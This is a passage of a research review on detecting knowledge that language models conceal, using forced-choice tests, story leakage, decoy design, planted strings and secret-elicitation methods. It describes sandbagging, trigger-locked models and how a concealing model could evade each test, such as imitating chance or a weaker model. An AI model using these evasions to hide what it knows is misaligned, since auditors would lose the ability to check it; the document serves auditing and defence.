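where *C*(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions out of 40. This gives about 0.00001 for no right answers, 0.00013 for one and 0.00087 for two. The probability of two or fewer is therefore about 0.001. A model that scores this low is very unlikely to be guessing.

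A model may know only some of the answers. If it knows a quarter of them, deliberately gets those questions wrong and guesses the rest, it will average 7.5 right out of 40, which is hard to distinguish from the average of 10 for guessing every answer. With 400 questions, it would average 75, while a guesser would average 100 with a standard deviation of 8.7, so the gap would be 2.9 standard deviations. An auditor can easily put 400 questions to a model, though few people would sit through that many.

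The calculation assumes that a model without the knowledge is equally likely to choose any option. A preference for one position can violate this assumption. For example, a model that always chooses option A will score far below 25% if A is rarely correct. The auditor can prevent this by asking each question four times and rotating the options, so that the right answer appears once in each position. A model that always chooses A then gets exactly a quarter right.

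Rotation doesn't help if the model has learned common misconceptions and the decoys include them. Such a model could score well below chance while answering honestly. The auditor could check for this by giving the same questions to similarly capable models that have no reason to conceal anything. If they also score below chance, the questions are probably the cause.

One model in Dingeto's study had learned to answer wrongly unless the prompt contained a trigger, and to suppress the internal signal that the recognition readout detects. Neither the usual readout nor several stronger ones identified the right options better than the unknown-item baseline. Yet the model answered only 11% of questions correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing. On a 100-question test, guessing would produce a score that low about once in 2,500 attempts.

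Dingeto concludes that the model must still compute the right answer somewhere. A learned shortcut, such as avoiding the most detailed option, is unlikely to explain the whole result. In another of Dingeto's experiments, a classifier given only the wording of the options found the right one 30% of the time. A model that avoided the classifier's choice and picked evenly among the other three options would still be right 23% of the time. To get down to 11%, a model almost certainly needs some knowledge of the subject. So a very simple test of the answers can find knowledge that a sophisticated test of the activations misses.

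But this happened because the training rewarded wrong answers, and a model can conceal knowledge without scoring below chance. Van der Weij and colleagues showed in *AI Sandbagging* (2024) that developers can prompt or train models to aim for a particular accuracy on a test. A model that can aim for 40% can presumably also aim for 25%. Tice and colleagues describe password-locked models as imitating a much less capable model when the password is missing. A weaker model usually knows some of the answers, so a good imitation should score at or above chance.

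A score well below chance is strong evidence that the model knows the information if the questions are sound, but a score at chance is no evidence that it doesn't.

### Patterns in repeated answers

A model that aims to score exactly at chance passes the basic test because the test only counts right answers. The auditor can get more information by repeating the questions with the options in a different order. The table shows what to expect if a model answers 40 four-option questions with the options in each of their four rotations, giving 160 answers.

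| How the model answers | Right answers | Questions right in all four orders | Questions right in none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random each time | 40 | 0.2 | 12.7 |
| Always chooses the first option | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Knows all the answers, gives 10 of them and avoids the other 30 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Knows 10 answers and is firmly mistaken about the other 30 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Knows all the answers but gives each one with a random one in four chance | 40 | 0.2 | 12.7 |

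The number of right answers is the same in every case. A model that picks in advance which 10 questions to answer correctly differs from a guesser, because it gets the same questions right however the auditor arranges the options. But an honest model that knows 10 answers and has firm misconceptions about the rest produces the same numbers.

The wrong answers may help to distinguish a misconception from concealment. A model with a misconception should keep choosing the same wrong option, while a model that only avoids the truth has no particular reason to stick to one decoy, so its answers may move among all three but never include the right option. If the auditor asks a question 12 times, a model that guesses at random will miss the right option every time with a probability of 0.75¹², or about 3%. In a test of 40 questions, that should happen on about one. If it happens on 30, the model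 is probably avoiding the right answers, unless they look implausible even to models that don't know them. A more careful concealer could avoid this pattern by sticking to one decoy per question.

No analysis of the answers can expose a model that picks each right answer at random with a probability of 25%, because its answers have the same distribution as guesses. People find it hard to be this random, but it need not be hard for a language model. The software that runs a model usually draws each word at random from probabilities the model calculates. If training gave each option a probability of 25%, the model would imitate guessing perfectly.

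The order of the answers is also less useful with models. A person switches between answers too often because he remembers his earlier ones and tries to balance them, but a model that receives each question in a separate conversation has none to remember. An auditor looking for human-like patterns would have to put all the questions into one conversation, and I know of no reason to expect every model to show the same patterns.

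Varying the difficulty of the questions may work better. Orthey and colleagues describe a patient whose doctors suspected him of faking memory loss. He had to memorize a five-digit number and then pick it from two alternatives after 5, 10 or 15 seconds. A five-year-old could do this at all three delays. The patient scored at chance after 5 seconds and below chance after the longer delays, apparently because he thought a longer delay should make the task harder.

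An auditor could also include questions that much weaker models answer easily. A model that scores at chance on those while writing fluently about related subjects probably isn't showing everything it knows. But a model that has learned to imitate a particular weaker model will get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, so this check won't catch it either.

### Traces in unrelated writing

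An auditor could ask the model for a story instead of asking about the hidden subject, and look for signs that the model is withholding something. This would be especially useful if the auditor didn't know which subject to ask about. Two studies from 2026 tried this and got apparently opposite results.

The story classifier in *Seamless Deception* easily identified models trained to conceal knowledge of a topic, but did much worse on models told in the prompt to conceal it. The topics were athletes, politicians, cities, wars and philosophy. When the classifier was trained only on other models hiding other topics, it mostly failed to identify the models that had been told to conceal.

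Ten computer science graduate students did little better than guessing when they tried the same task with one model. After seeing labelled examples, they were right 64% of the time about the instructed version and 70% about the trained one. They also disagreed a lot about individual stories, especially those by the instructed model.

The researchers tested Qwen3 models ranging from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Instructed concealment was harder to detect in the larger models, even when the classifier had been trained on stories by the same model it was tested on. Trained concealment remained easy to detect at every size.

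Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, found much clearer traces. They put a secret word such as "violin" or "patience" in a model's prompt, told the model not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second copy of the model then read two stories written with different secrets and had to match one of them to a given word. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In another condition, they told the model writing the story to avoid any theme or image connected with the word.

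| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid anything connected with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% |

None of the stories contained the secret word, but many described things closely related to it. When its secret word was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. Sonnet, whose word was "violin", described a stringed instrument and a bow. A reader could sometimes name the word without a list of options. Opus did so for 14 of 30 stories it had written, with up to 20 guesses per story.

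Telling the models to try harder usually replaced one clue with another. When Opus had to avoid "patience", it wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives away at more than 90 miles an hour. Stories like this have less to do with the secret word than an ordinary story does, so the guesser chose the wrong one. With GPT-5.4's stories, the guesser was wrong 91% of the time, so an auditor who reversed its choices would almost always be right. The forced-choice test catches people who make the same mistake by avoiding too many right answers.

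In practice, an auditor would have to know when to reverse the choices. Holtzman and West told the guesser to look for conspicuous absences, which raised its accuracy to 60% for Opus and 70% for Grok, but accuracy stayed below 50% for most of the other models. Reading more stories by the same model can help. When Sonnet had to avoid its secret word, it usually wrote about lighthouse keepers, whatever the word was (10 or 11 times in 15 attempts). When the word was "lighthouse", it set the story in a hospital waiting room.

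The percentages are less precise than 420 comparisons per model would suggest, because those comparisons reuse only 15 stories. GPT-5.4's 42% includes 100% accuracy for "entropy" and 0% for "bracket", so changing a few words could shift the total considerably. However, the researchers repeated the main experiment on five of the models with two other sets of words. The same four models stayed above 50% each time and GPT-5.4 stayed below, so the basic result doesn't depend on one particular set of words.

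The effect also grew with model size, unlike the traces in *Seamless Deception*. Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters leaked nothing detectable, but the guesser was right 84% of the time for one with 70 billion. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models keep track of the prompt better over a long text. Larger models can also write a wider variety of stories, which leaves more choices for the secret to influence.

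### Why the two studies disagree

The guesser in *Can You Keep a Secret?* knew the word and compared two stories, much as an examiner compares responses to a ring and a watch. The classifier in *Seamless Deception* had to decide whether a model was hiding anything at all, using patterns from models that were hiding something else. This difference matters because a story about a stringed instrument is strong evidence for "violin" if someone suggests the word, but otherwise looks like any other story about a musician.

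The studies also gave the models different amounts of freedom. In *Seamless Deception* each story had to follow a writing prompt, whereas Holtzman and West let the models write about anything. The pair's other tasks suggest that this freedom matters. Long jokes revealed the secret word for several models, but short jokes revealed it for none. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words, so the secret had no effect on the joke in those cases.

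The studies also differ in where the secret was. Holtzman and West put the word in a very short prompt, so it could easily influence the model's choice of setting or character. This alone seems to explain most of the leakage, because when the prompt gave the word without asking for secrecy, the guesser was right at least 97% of the time for four of five models. In *Seamless Deception*, the instructed models' prompt contained only the name of the topic and an order to refuse questions about it. Their knowledge of athletes was in their weights, along with everything else they had learned, and nothing in an unrelated story would make them use it.

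*Can You Keep a Secret?* is therefore good evidence that a hidden prompt can influence what a model writes, but it doesn't show that stories reveal facts learned in training. An auditor who suspects a company has given its chatbot secret instructions could ask the chatbot for many stories and check whether they fit the suspected subject better than several equally plausible subjects. The company might defeat this test by adding a distraction. When Holtzman and West told Llama 4 to concentrate on a second word, the guesser could no longer identify the real secret, but identified the second word 71% of the time.

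The auditor has to raise the subject directly to test for knowledge in the model's weights, for example with forced-choice questions. These questions give a clear result only if the model avoids the true answer more often than it would by guessing.

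## How can decoys be made equally plausible to a model that does not know?

An auditor can make the options roughly equal in plausibility by drawing them all from the same source, but some will usually still be easier to guess. The auditor therefore also has to measure how often a model without the knowledge picks the right option. The best way is to give the same questions to a comparison model that cannot know the answers, because its developers trained it too early or kept the relevant text out of its training data. The auditor doesn't need this measurement if someone drew the secret at random and planted it in the training text, because the auditor can then calculate the risk of a false result even if the model finds some options more plausible than others.

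### How examiners check decoys on people

A response to "ring" is evidence of knowledge only if someone without that knowledge would not have responded in the same way. *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* reviews ten years of Japanese court decisions involving the polygraph. In many cases, the legal professionals focused on whether something other than committing the crime could explain the response. The defendant might have heard the detail from interrogators or through rumours, or had a private reason to worry about it. The defendant might also have guessed it, and good decoys protect against this.

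Japanese examiners show the examinee all the items before the test, which reveals some problems with the list. Ben-Shakhar cites an experiment in which this preview did not make the test less valid. But the examinee can only mention problems he is aware of, and he may not notice that the ring is the only item on the list worth stealing.

A more direct check is to ask people who know nothing about the crime which item they would pick. Ashkenazi and colleagues did this with their questions about a college and dropped those on which 20 outsiders clearly favoured one answer. However, a check with only 20 people can miss a serious flaw. Suppose two in five uninformed people would pick the critical item from five options, when only one in five would if the options were equally plausible. If the examiner rejects any question on which at least 8 of the 20 pick the critical item, the examiner will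 miss this flaw 42% of the time.

### How models find answers they do not know

A model can pick the right option from its wording, from general knowledge or by eliminating the others. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) gives an example from the biology part of WMDP, the set of hazardous-knowledge questions that Dingeto also used. The question is what the enzyme RNA-dependent RNA polymerase does when influenza viruses multiply. The right option, that it copies the virus's RNA and makes messenger RNA from it, is the longest of the four and the only one that describes making RNA from RNA, which is what the enzyme's name means. A model could therefore choose it without having learned anything about influenza.

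Models can even do well without seeing the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four language models only the answer options from three multiple-choice tests. In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and test, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer letter. LLaMA-2 70B reached 58.5% on HellaSwag, a four-option test about how everyday scenes continue. People wrote the right answers in HellaSwag and a language model wrote the decoys, so the tested models may have picked up on the difference in style.

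Balepur and colleagues then looked for the cause, and memorization of the tests did not seem to explain it. They showed models questions with four identical or blank options, so that a model could name the right letter only if it remembered it, and the models almost never beat the baseline. On two of the three tests, models did worse when they judged each option alone than when they saw all four, which suggests that they were comparing the options.

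Sometimes a model can infer a question from the answer options alone. If the options are Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, the question is probably about the capital of Australia. Balepur and colleagues gave LLaMA-2 only the options and had it guess the question before choosing an answer. They examined 43 science items where it chose correctly and where one of the options answered the question it had guessed. In 42% of these, the guessed question had the same meaning as the original.

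An options-only test is an imperfect control. A model has to know the capital of Australia to choose Canberra, so choosing it doesn't show that the decoys are weak. The result is easier to interpret if it comes from a model that lacks the knowledge, or from a rule that doesn't use any knowledge.

One such rule is to choose the longest option. O'Brien and colleagues found that it scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing would score 25%. Three language models that saw only the options scored between 50% and 55%. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, had a reported knowledge cutoff three months before WMDP's release, so it is unlikely to have memorized the answers. All three models were right on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 32%. If their successes had been unrelated, they would all have been right on only 14%, so they probably relied on many of the same cues.

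O'Brien and colleagues removed these 405 questions and kept the other 868. They had trained their own models from scratch, some on text with documents about dangerous biology filtered out, so they could check how well the removal worked. The table shows how often the models answered correctly when given both the question and the options.

| Training text | All questions | The 405 removed | The 868 kept |
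|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 53% | 73% | 43% |
| Strongly filtered | 40% | 49% | 35% |
| Weakly filtered | 41% | 57% | 34% |

Even on the cleaned questions, the filtered models scored about six standard deviations above guessing. Filtering removed only about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing.

The filter may have missed some relevant facts, but another result suggests that much of the filtered models' remaining lead over chance came from comparing the options. When the researchers scored each answer separately by its probability, without showing the model the alternatives, the filtered models fell to about chance. This version was harder for every model, and even the unfiltered model scored only 36%.

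O'Brien and colleagues also trained filtered models on biology papers that another language model had rewritten to be false. This should not have taught the models any right answers, yet it often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that the models became familiar enough with biological concepts to exploit cues in the questions. A score of 34% on a four-option test is therefore weak evidence of knowledge, however many questions the auditor asks.

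### Finding the original among paraphrases

Researchers who study copyright have worked on a closely related problem. To test whether a developer trained a model on a particular book, they need false options that a model that has not seen the book would be as likely to choose as the true one.

Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DE-COP*, took passages from 165 books and had Claude 2 write three paraphrases of each passage. They then asked other models, and a newer version of Claude, to pick out the original wording. They repeated each question with the four options in all 24 possible orders, so thirty passages from one book would give 720 answers. The book's score is the share of answers that are correct.

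This is close to a Concealed Information Test, with the original wording as the critical item. But it measures familiarity with a text, and it relies on answers that a model trained to conceal could change.

Duarte and colleagues tested models on books published in 2023 or later, which the models cannot have seen because their training had already ended. They compared these with books from 2021 or earlier, many of them best-sellers. On the older books, ChatGPT picked the original wording 72% of the time and Claude 2.1 picked it 73% of the time. Across five other models, the AUC for separating older books from newer ones averaged 0.92.

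The paraphrases are not ideal decoys, because a language model wrote them and a person wrote the original. Duarte and colleagues gave ten people the same task, and their answers were right only 34% of the time. The people also did better on newer books, whereas the models did better on older ones. This counts against the idea that the originals stand out more in older books. But some of the ten were not native English speakers and may have struggled with old-fashioned prose. A language model may also detect differences in style that people miss.

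A model may more easily reject decoys written by a model from its own family. Claude 2.1 separated older from newer books with an AUC of 0.95 when Claude 2 had written the paraphrases used as decoys, but 0.88 when ChatGPT had. An auditor should therefore avoid writing decoys with the model under test or a close relative.

*Copyright Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some decoys in the DE-COP data were empty entries, error messages or half-finished sentences, and that the paraphrases ranged from a fifth to two and a half times the length of the original. If one of three decoys is an error message, a model that doesn't know the answer can rule it out, which raises its chance of guessing correctly from one in four to one in three.

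Presenting the four options in every order removes the effect of position, but the 24 answers about one passage are not independent. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) tested DE-COP, which was designed to combine many passages from the same book, on 600 single passages. With all 24 orders for each passage, DE-COP scored only 58 to 63 out of 100.

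### Why different texts make a poor baseline

Nobody outside the developer can observe how the model would treat the older books if it had not been trained on them, so DE-COP uses newer books as a substitute. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that such substitutes cannot give a reliable false-alarm rate.

The most obvious problem is a difference in date. An article from 2023 mentions events and people that an article from 2016 could not. A detector that gives the two articles different scores may be responding to these differences, whether or not the model has seen either article.

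Comparing texts from just before and just after the model's training cutoff reduces this problem but creates others. Zhang and colleagues point out that a developer may have collected a particular source long before the stated cutoff, in which case the model was trained on neither group of texts. Developers also sometimes update a model without changing the stated cutoff, so the model may have been trained on texts that are supposed to be new to it.

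An author's unpublished drafts are imperfect decoys for the published text, because the final version is usually more polished and its publication changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random from a list, and that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained without the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because it would have learned the name from reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan sites.

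The Harry Potter problem matters only to an auditor who wants to prove that a developer used a particular document. Differences in date or style can also mislead a test of what the model knows.

Dingeto's unknown-item baseline has a similar weakness. A question is more likely to count as known if its wording helps the model answer correctly, so the wording of the unknown questions may give away less. In O'Brien and colleagues' results, the 405 questions with obvious shortcuts make up 44% of the questions the unfiltered model got right, but only 18% of those it got wrong. A baseline measured on the wrong answers would therefore understate how much the wording helps on the right ones. Dingeto requires correct answers in every rotation of the options, but this doesn't solve the problem because the longest option is still the longest in any position.

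Wording probably does not explain Dingeto's main results. On the MMLU exam questions, the classifier that used only the wording did just slightly better than guessing, unlike the recognition readout. The WMDP results are less secure, because wording alone separated concealed from unknown answers better there than on MMLU.

The shortcuts may also explain part of the unlearning results. In Zephyr, recognition fell only partway, and the readout still found the right option about as often as always choosing the longest option would on WMDP's biology questions. Zephyr's remaining recognition might therefore reflect sensitivity to wording instead of knowledge. The comparison is only suggestive, because Dingeto tested a selection of the questions, and in Qwen the readout fell well below that level.

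### Planting a random string

Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing the critical item at random. A news site could draw a random nine-digit number for each article and hide it in the page's code, where readers won't see it but a program gathering training text will collect it. An auditor can later rank that number against all the others that could have been drawn, by the probability the model assigns to each, as *The Secret Sharer* does.

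The false-alarm rate then follows from simple counting. Suppose there are *N* possible strings, and the auditor claims recognition if the planted one ranks among the top *k*. Whatever an ignorant model prefers, at most *k* strings can be in the top *k* places. The lottery did not depend on the model, so the chance that it picked one of those strings is at most

*k* / *N*

Random drawing can leave some decoys looking more plausible than others, but these differences don't raise the risk of a false alarm. This holds even if the model strongly prefers, for example, numbers with repeated digits.

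The exposure score from *The Secret Sharer*, log₂ *N* − log₂ (rank), expresses the same evidence in bits. If *N*, the number of possible strings, is 1,048,576 (2²⁰), a planted string that ranks first has an exposure of 20 − 0 = 20 bits, and one that ranks 1,024th has 20 − 10 = 10 bits. Each additional bit halves the probability that a model that does not know the string would rank it at least as high by chance, so that probability is about one in a thousand for 10 bits and one in a million for 20.

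The score makes it easy to compare tests of different sizes. A model that picks the right answer to ten four-option questions has found one combination out of 4¹⁰, which is also 1,048,576. If a lottery chose each right answer, this result would also score 20 bits. The one-in-five chance for a single police question follows from the same formula, with *k* = 1 and *N* = 5, but the police examiner has to assume that the items are equally plausible.

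*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses ranking to look for traces of secret codes added to fine-tuning data, the examples developers use to adapt a trained model to a task. It checks whether the model produces a code when prompted, and also whether the model assigns the true code a higher probability than the alternatives. The true code can rank first even if the model never writes it, so ranking can reveal a slight preference that the output does not show.

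A model trained to deny knowing the string might deliberately give it a low probability. But the counting argument works for any score the auditor chooses without knowing which string won the lottery. The auditor could instead rank the strings by the model's activations, for example with a readout like Dingeto's, though a direction fitted on right and wrong exam answers may not respond to a meaningless number. A random but meaningful detail, such as which of 16 cities hosted an invented meeting, may work better, although ranking first would then provide only 4 bits of evidence per detail.

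Random selection would also be a good way to test detection methods. Researchers could invent a set of facts, draw some at random, teach those to one model and train it to deny knowing them, and leave another model ignorant of them. They would know exactly which of the facts the first model had learned, and the facts they didn't draw would serve as decoys.

The auditor must choose one scoring method before the test, because trying five and reporting the best can raise the false-alarm rate up to fivefold. If there are too many possible strings to rank, the auditor can compare the planted one with 999 others drawn at random, but even then it would rank first by chance one time in a thousand. If the aim is to prove that the developer used a particular document, the string must also appear in no other text.

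The main limitation is that someone has to plant the string before the developer collects the data. An auditor testing whether a model knows about a real theft or pathogen cannot choose the facts at random.

### A design for facts nobody drew at random

For existing facts, an auditor can come close to a lottery by using the right answer to one question as a decoy for another. Suppose thieves robbed four shops, taking a ring from the first, a watch from the second, a brooch from the third and a necklace from the fourth. The auditor asks what was stolen from each shop and offers the same four options every time. A model that always picks "watch" will be right about one shop in four, which is the 25% expected from guessing, so cues in the options alone cannot raise the total. Balepur and colleagues recommend a related format, in which a small change to the question reverses the right answer.

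All the answers should be of the same kind and come from the same source. For example, the auditor could copy the description of each stolen item from the same police database. If the auditor rewrites one description for clarity, they should rewrite the others in the same way.

In some subjects, questions can't share their options, so an auditor has to write separate decoys for each question. An options-only control can then identify the worst questions. O'Brien and colleagues' rule removes a question if three models all find the answer from the options alone. It is easy to apply and would discard only 1.6% of sound questions by chance. However, their filtered models showed that the remaining questions can still favour the right answer.

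The auditor should present the options in every order and average the results for each question. Order affects the model's activations as well as its answers. Most language models process text from left to right, so with four options, the activations for the last option can reflect the other three, while those for the first cannot. Four options have 24 possible orders, and the auditor should count the average across them as one result, not 24.

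These steps do not remove clues that depend on the question. If one of the robbed shops is called Miller's Clocks, a model may guess "watch" without knowing anything about the theft. To measure the effect of such clues, the auditor gives the same questions to a comparison model that cannot know the answers. This model plays the same role as the outsiders in Ashkenazi and colleagues' study. The honest checkpoint that Dingeto uses to detect concealment cannot serve as the comparison model, because it knows the answers.

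An older model is the cheapest choice if the facts are recent. The auditor should choose one that finished training well before the events, since official cutoff dates are not always accurate. A model trained on filtered text can be a closer match. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models had the same design and scored almost the same on general exam questions (45% and 46%). The researchers also gave both kinds extra training on multiple-choice questions to see whether the filtered models scored lower on biology only because they were less used to the format. Both kinds gained about two points on the cleaned biology questions, so the gap remained.

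Such a match is expensive. O'Brien and colleagues' training runs cost $476,000 in total, for models of only 6.9 billion parameters. They have released the models, but these would be a poor match for a much more capable system, which can infer more from the same clues.

If the auditor uses an activation readout, they need to fit a separate recognition direction for each model, using questions that the model answers correctly and honestly. The auditor then compares how often the readout identifies the right option in each model.

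Suppose the auditor asks 400 questions about a company's unpublished accident reports. The readout finds the right option 52% of the time in the suspected model and 34% of the time in an older model that cannot have seen the reports. The 18-point difference is about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Comparing each model with the 25% expected from guessing would be misleading, because even the older model is more than four standard deviations above that level.

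Part of the suspected model's lead might still come from better guessing. The auditor can check this with similar questions about reports written after both models finished training. If the readout finds the right option 39% of the time in the suspected model and 34% in the older one, about 5 points of the 18-point lead probably come from better guessing, and the auditor should treat only the other 13 as evidence of knowledge.

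## Can the test find a secret the examiner does not know?

The test can find an unknown secret if the examiner's list of options contains it, but it makes more mistakes than when the examiner knows the answer beforehand. Japanese police use it this way to look for missing people and weapons. Researchers who study language models have mostly tried to get the secret out of the model directly, without a list. They have uncovered many secrets, but their methods usually produce a guess even when there is nothing to find, and nobody knows how often the guesses would be wrong in a real audit.

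### The missing woman

*Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* gives the example of a suspect who the police think knows where a missing woman is. The examiner asks him whether she is in City A, B, C, D, E or another city. If he responds differently to City C than to the others, the police search there first.

"Another city" is on the list in case the examiner left out the right answer. A suspect who knows the right city is not listed should respond to that option, and the examiner can then draw up a new list.

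Examiners can check a suspect's story in the same way. One man who had sold a stolen ring said he had found it on the road. An examiner could ask him about the alternatives, such as that someone gave it to him, that he bought it, or that he stole it alone or with an accomplice. A stronger response to one of these suggests that his story is false and points to what really happened. If he responds to all of them alike, Japanese examiners count this in his favour, although the test misses some people who are hiding something.

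A false alarm does less harm in a search than in a trial. If the suspect responds to City C only because his sister lives there, the police waste some time looking there. Courts rarely hear about the results of searching tests unless the police find evidence that supports them.

### What the examiner loses

In an ordinary test with six questions, the examiner adds up the responses to the six critical items. In a searching test, the examiner doesn't know which responses to add. Taking the largest response to each question doesn't help, because some item always draws the largest response. Even an examinee who knew nothing would then get the maximum score under Lykken's scoring rule.

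The largest of several responses tends to be well above average, even when the person knows nothing. If his responses to five cities vary only at random, the largest will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above his mean. With 100 cities, it will be about 2.5. The examiner therefore needs a stricter threshold than in an ordinary test, and the longer the list, the stricter the threshold must be.

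Private associations also cause more trouble in a searching test than in an ordinary one. If a man has just bought a watch, his response to "watch" doesn't incriminate him in an ordinary test, because the examiner knows that the thief took a ring. In a searching test, the same response would lead the examiner to conclude that the thief took a watch.

### The randomisation test

Matsuda and colleagues propose a randomisation test to judge whether a response stands out. Suppose the examiner names five cities five times each and records 25 skin conductance responses. The five responses to City C average 0.8 units and the other 20 average 0.5, a difference of 0.3. The examiner wants to know how often a difference this large would arise if the suspect responded to all the cities alike.

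If he did, it would not matter which five responses we labelled "City C". A computer therefore picks five of the 25 at random, gives them that label, and calculates the difference between their average and that of the other 20. It does this 1,000 times. If the real difference would rank eighth among the 1,000 random ones, the *p*-value is 8/1,000, or 0.008. A small *p*-value means that random variation would rarely produce a difference that large.

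The examiner combines several measures, such as skin conductance and heart rate, by multiplying their *p*-values. The computer does the same for each random relabelling, and the rank of the real product among these products gives the combined *p*-value. The method doesn't need a database of other people's responses or assume that responses follow a bell curve.

In a searching test, the examiner calculates a *p*-value for each city and looks at the smallest. With five cities, someone who knows nothing has five chances to produce a small *p*-value, so a threshold of 0.05 could flag up to 25% of such people. A threshold of 0.01 keeps the risk to 5% at most.

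Matsuda and colleagues tested thresholds on the recordings from their mock ring theft, first using their knowledge that the ring was the critical item and then as if they did not know. The table shows their stricter thresholds for the ordinary test and their suggested thresholds for the searching test. The last two columns exclude inconclusive results.

| Test | Threshold for recognition | Inconclusive | Thieves correctly identified | Innocent people correctly identified |
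|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | *d* above 0.4 | 45% | 89% | 100% |
| Searching | *d* above 0.6 | 55% | 64% | 100% |
| Ordinary | *p* below 0.025 | 41% | 94% | 100% |
| Searching | *p* below 0.01 | 44% | 80% | 92% |

When the examiner doesn't know the answer, the test mainly misses more thieves. The figures probably overstate its accuracy somewhat, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same recordings they used to measure accuracy, and they say others should check them on new data. The randomisation test also doesn't show why a response stands out, so a private association can produce a very small *p*-value.

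### Experiments on people

In one of the early experiments Ben-Shakhar describes, Meijer and colleagues (2010) told 12 people the details of a planned terror attack. Averaging their skin conductance identified the right option on all three questions. But everyone in the experiment knew the answers, whereas the police may have arrested people who don't.

In a 2011 experiment, Meixner and Rosenfeld tested people who had planned a mock attack and people who knew nothing about it. They compared each person's largest average P300 with the second largest. This is a sensible safeguard, since the largest response will exceed the average even in someone who knows nothing. They detected 10 of the 12 planners with no false positives, but identified only 21 of the 36 details, so they were much better at telling who knew about the attack than at finding out what the plan was.

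If the police have several suspects, they can pool responses across people instead of questions. Breska and colleagues (2012) reanalysed data from three earlier experiments as if they didn't know the right answers. One of their methods averages each item's responses across all suspects. Those who know the answer respond to the same item, while private associations tend to affect different items in different people. Once the averages point to an answer, the examiner can score each suspect on it as in an ordinary test.

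The other method compares the suspects' whole patterns of responses, which should be similar only among people who share the secret. In most cases both methods identified all the critical items, and they distinguished people who had the knowledge from people who didn't almost as well as an ordinary test does. Both methods needed at least two suspects who knew the answers, and preferably five or more.

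Pooling responses from several suspects can make the right answer much easier to find. Suppose that knowing the right city raises a suspect's response to it by 1 unit on average, and that every response varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. With five cities and one suspect who knows the answer, the right city draws the largest response 49% of the time. Averaging over ten suspects raises this to 96% if all of them know the answer and to 68% if only five do.

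In *The concealed information test with a continuously moving stimulus*, Wolsink, Meijer and colleagues (2024) replaced the list with a map. They showed 81 participants a road from Kabul to Islamabad and told about half of them where a fictitious terrorist group planned to plant a bomb. Each participant then watched a dot travel along the road four times, for 110 seconds each time. The researchers analysed data from 79 people.

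When the dot passed the bomb's location, the informed participants sweated more and breathed less than the others. The largest differences had a *d* of 0.71 to 0.77 for skin conductance and 0.62 to 0.71 for respiration, about half the usual values for an ordinary test. If the police searched the quarter of the road around an informed participant's strongest skin response, they would find the bomb about 45% of the time, compared with 25% for a random quarter.

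The result is only a first indication. The researchers hadn't fixed their analysis in advance, and they chose some settings after seeing how well these narrowed the search. They also asked 30 students where a bomb was likely to be and chose an unlikely spot so that uninformed participants wouldn't respond to it, whereas real attackers may well choose a likely one.

### Language models trained to keep a secret

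Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) created a similar problem for AI auditors in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained three families of models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it.

The secret-word models play a guessing game in which they give hints about a word, such as "gold", but never say it. The word doesn't appear in their training text, so they must infer it from examples of hints. The gender models answer personal questions as if the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man), but say they don't know the user's gender. The secret-instruction models receive an ordinary question and an encoded instruction, for example to write the answer as a telegram. They follow the instruction but don't reveal it.

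The researchers confirmed that the models had learned their secrets. For example, when asked for a hint about any word it liked, a secret-word model usually gave one about its secret word.

A smaller language model then acted as the auditor and had to name the secret. It was given the kind of secret to look for, one exchange with the secret-keeping model, and whatever an elicitation method had extracted. It got one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. The researchers made sure that the auditor guessing the instruction couldn't decode it.

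Some of the methods used the model's internal states. The logit lens, for example, turns an earlier layer's activations into a prediction of the next word, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. A related method finds the words whose numerical representations are most similar to the activations. The researchers also used sparse autoencoders and gave the auditor either descriptions of the most distinctive features or the words closest to those features.

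Other methods used only text. In one, the auditor wrote the beginning of the model's answer and let the model finish it. In another, the model had to write the user's side of the conversation, where its training in secrecy might not apply. The researchers also tried showing the model many examples of an assistant giving away secrets, and they tried adding random noise to its activations.

The table shows the results when the exchange was a direct attempt to make the model reveal its secret. The word and gender figures are percentages of correct guesses. The instruction figures are scores out of 100 for how closely the best of the five guesses matched the instruction.

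| What the auditor received | Secret word | Secret instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange alone | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| Logit lens | 4 | 21 | 66 |
| Words most similar to the activations | 3 | 52 | 58 |
| Descriptions of features | 1 | 26 | 87 |
| Words closest to the features | 3 | 42 | 61 |
| Answers under random noise | 1 | 17 | 57 |
| Answers after many examples of disclosure | 2 | 18 | 56 |
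| An answer that the auditor began | 4 | 96 | 95 |
| The user's side, written by the model | 7 | 97 | 98 |

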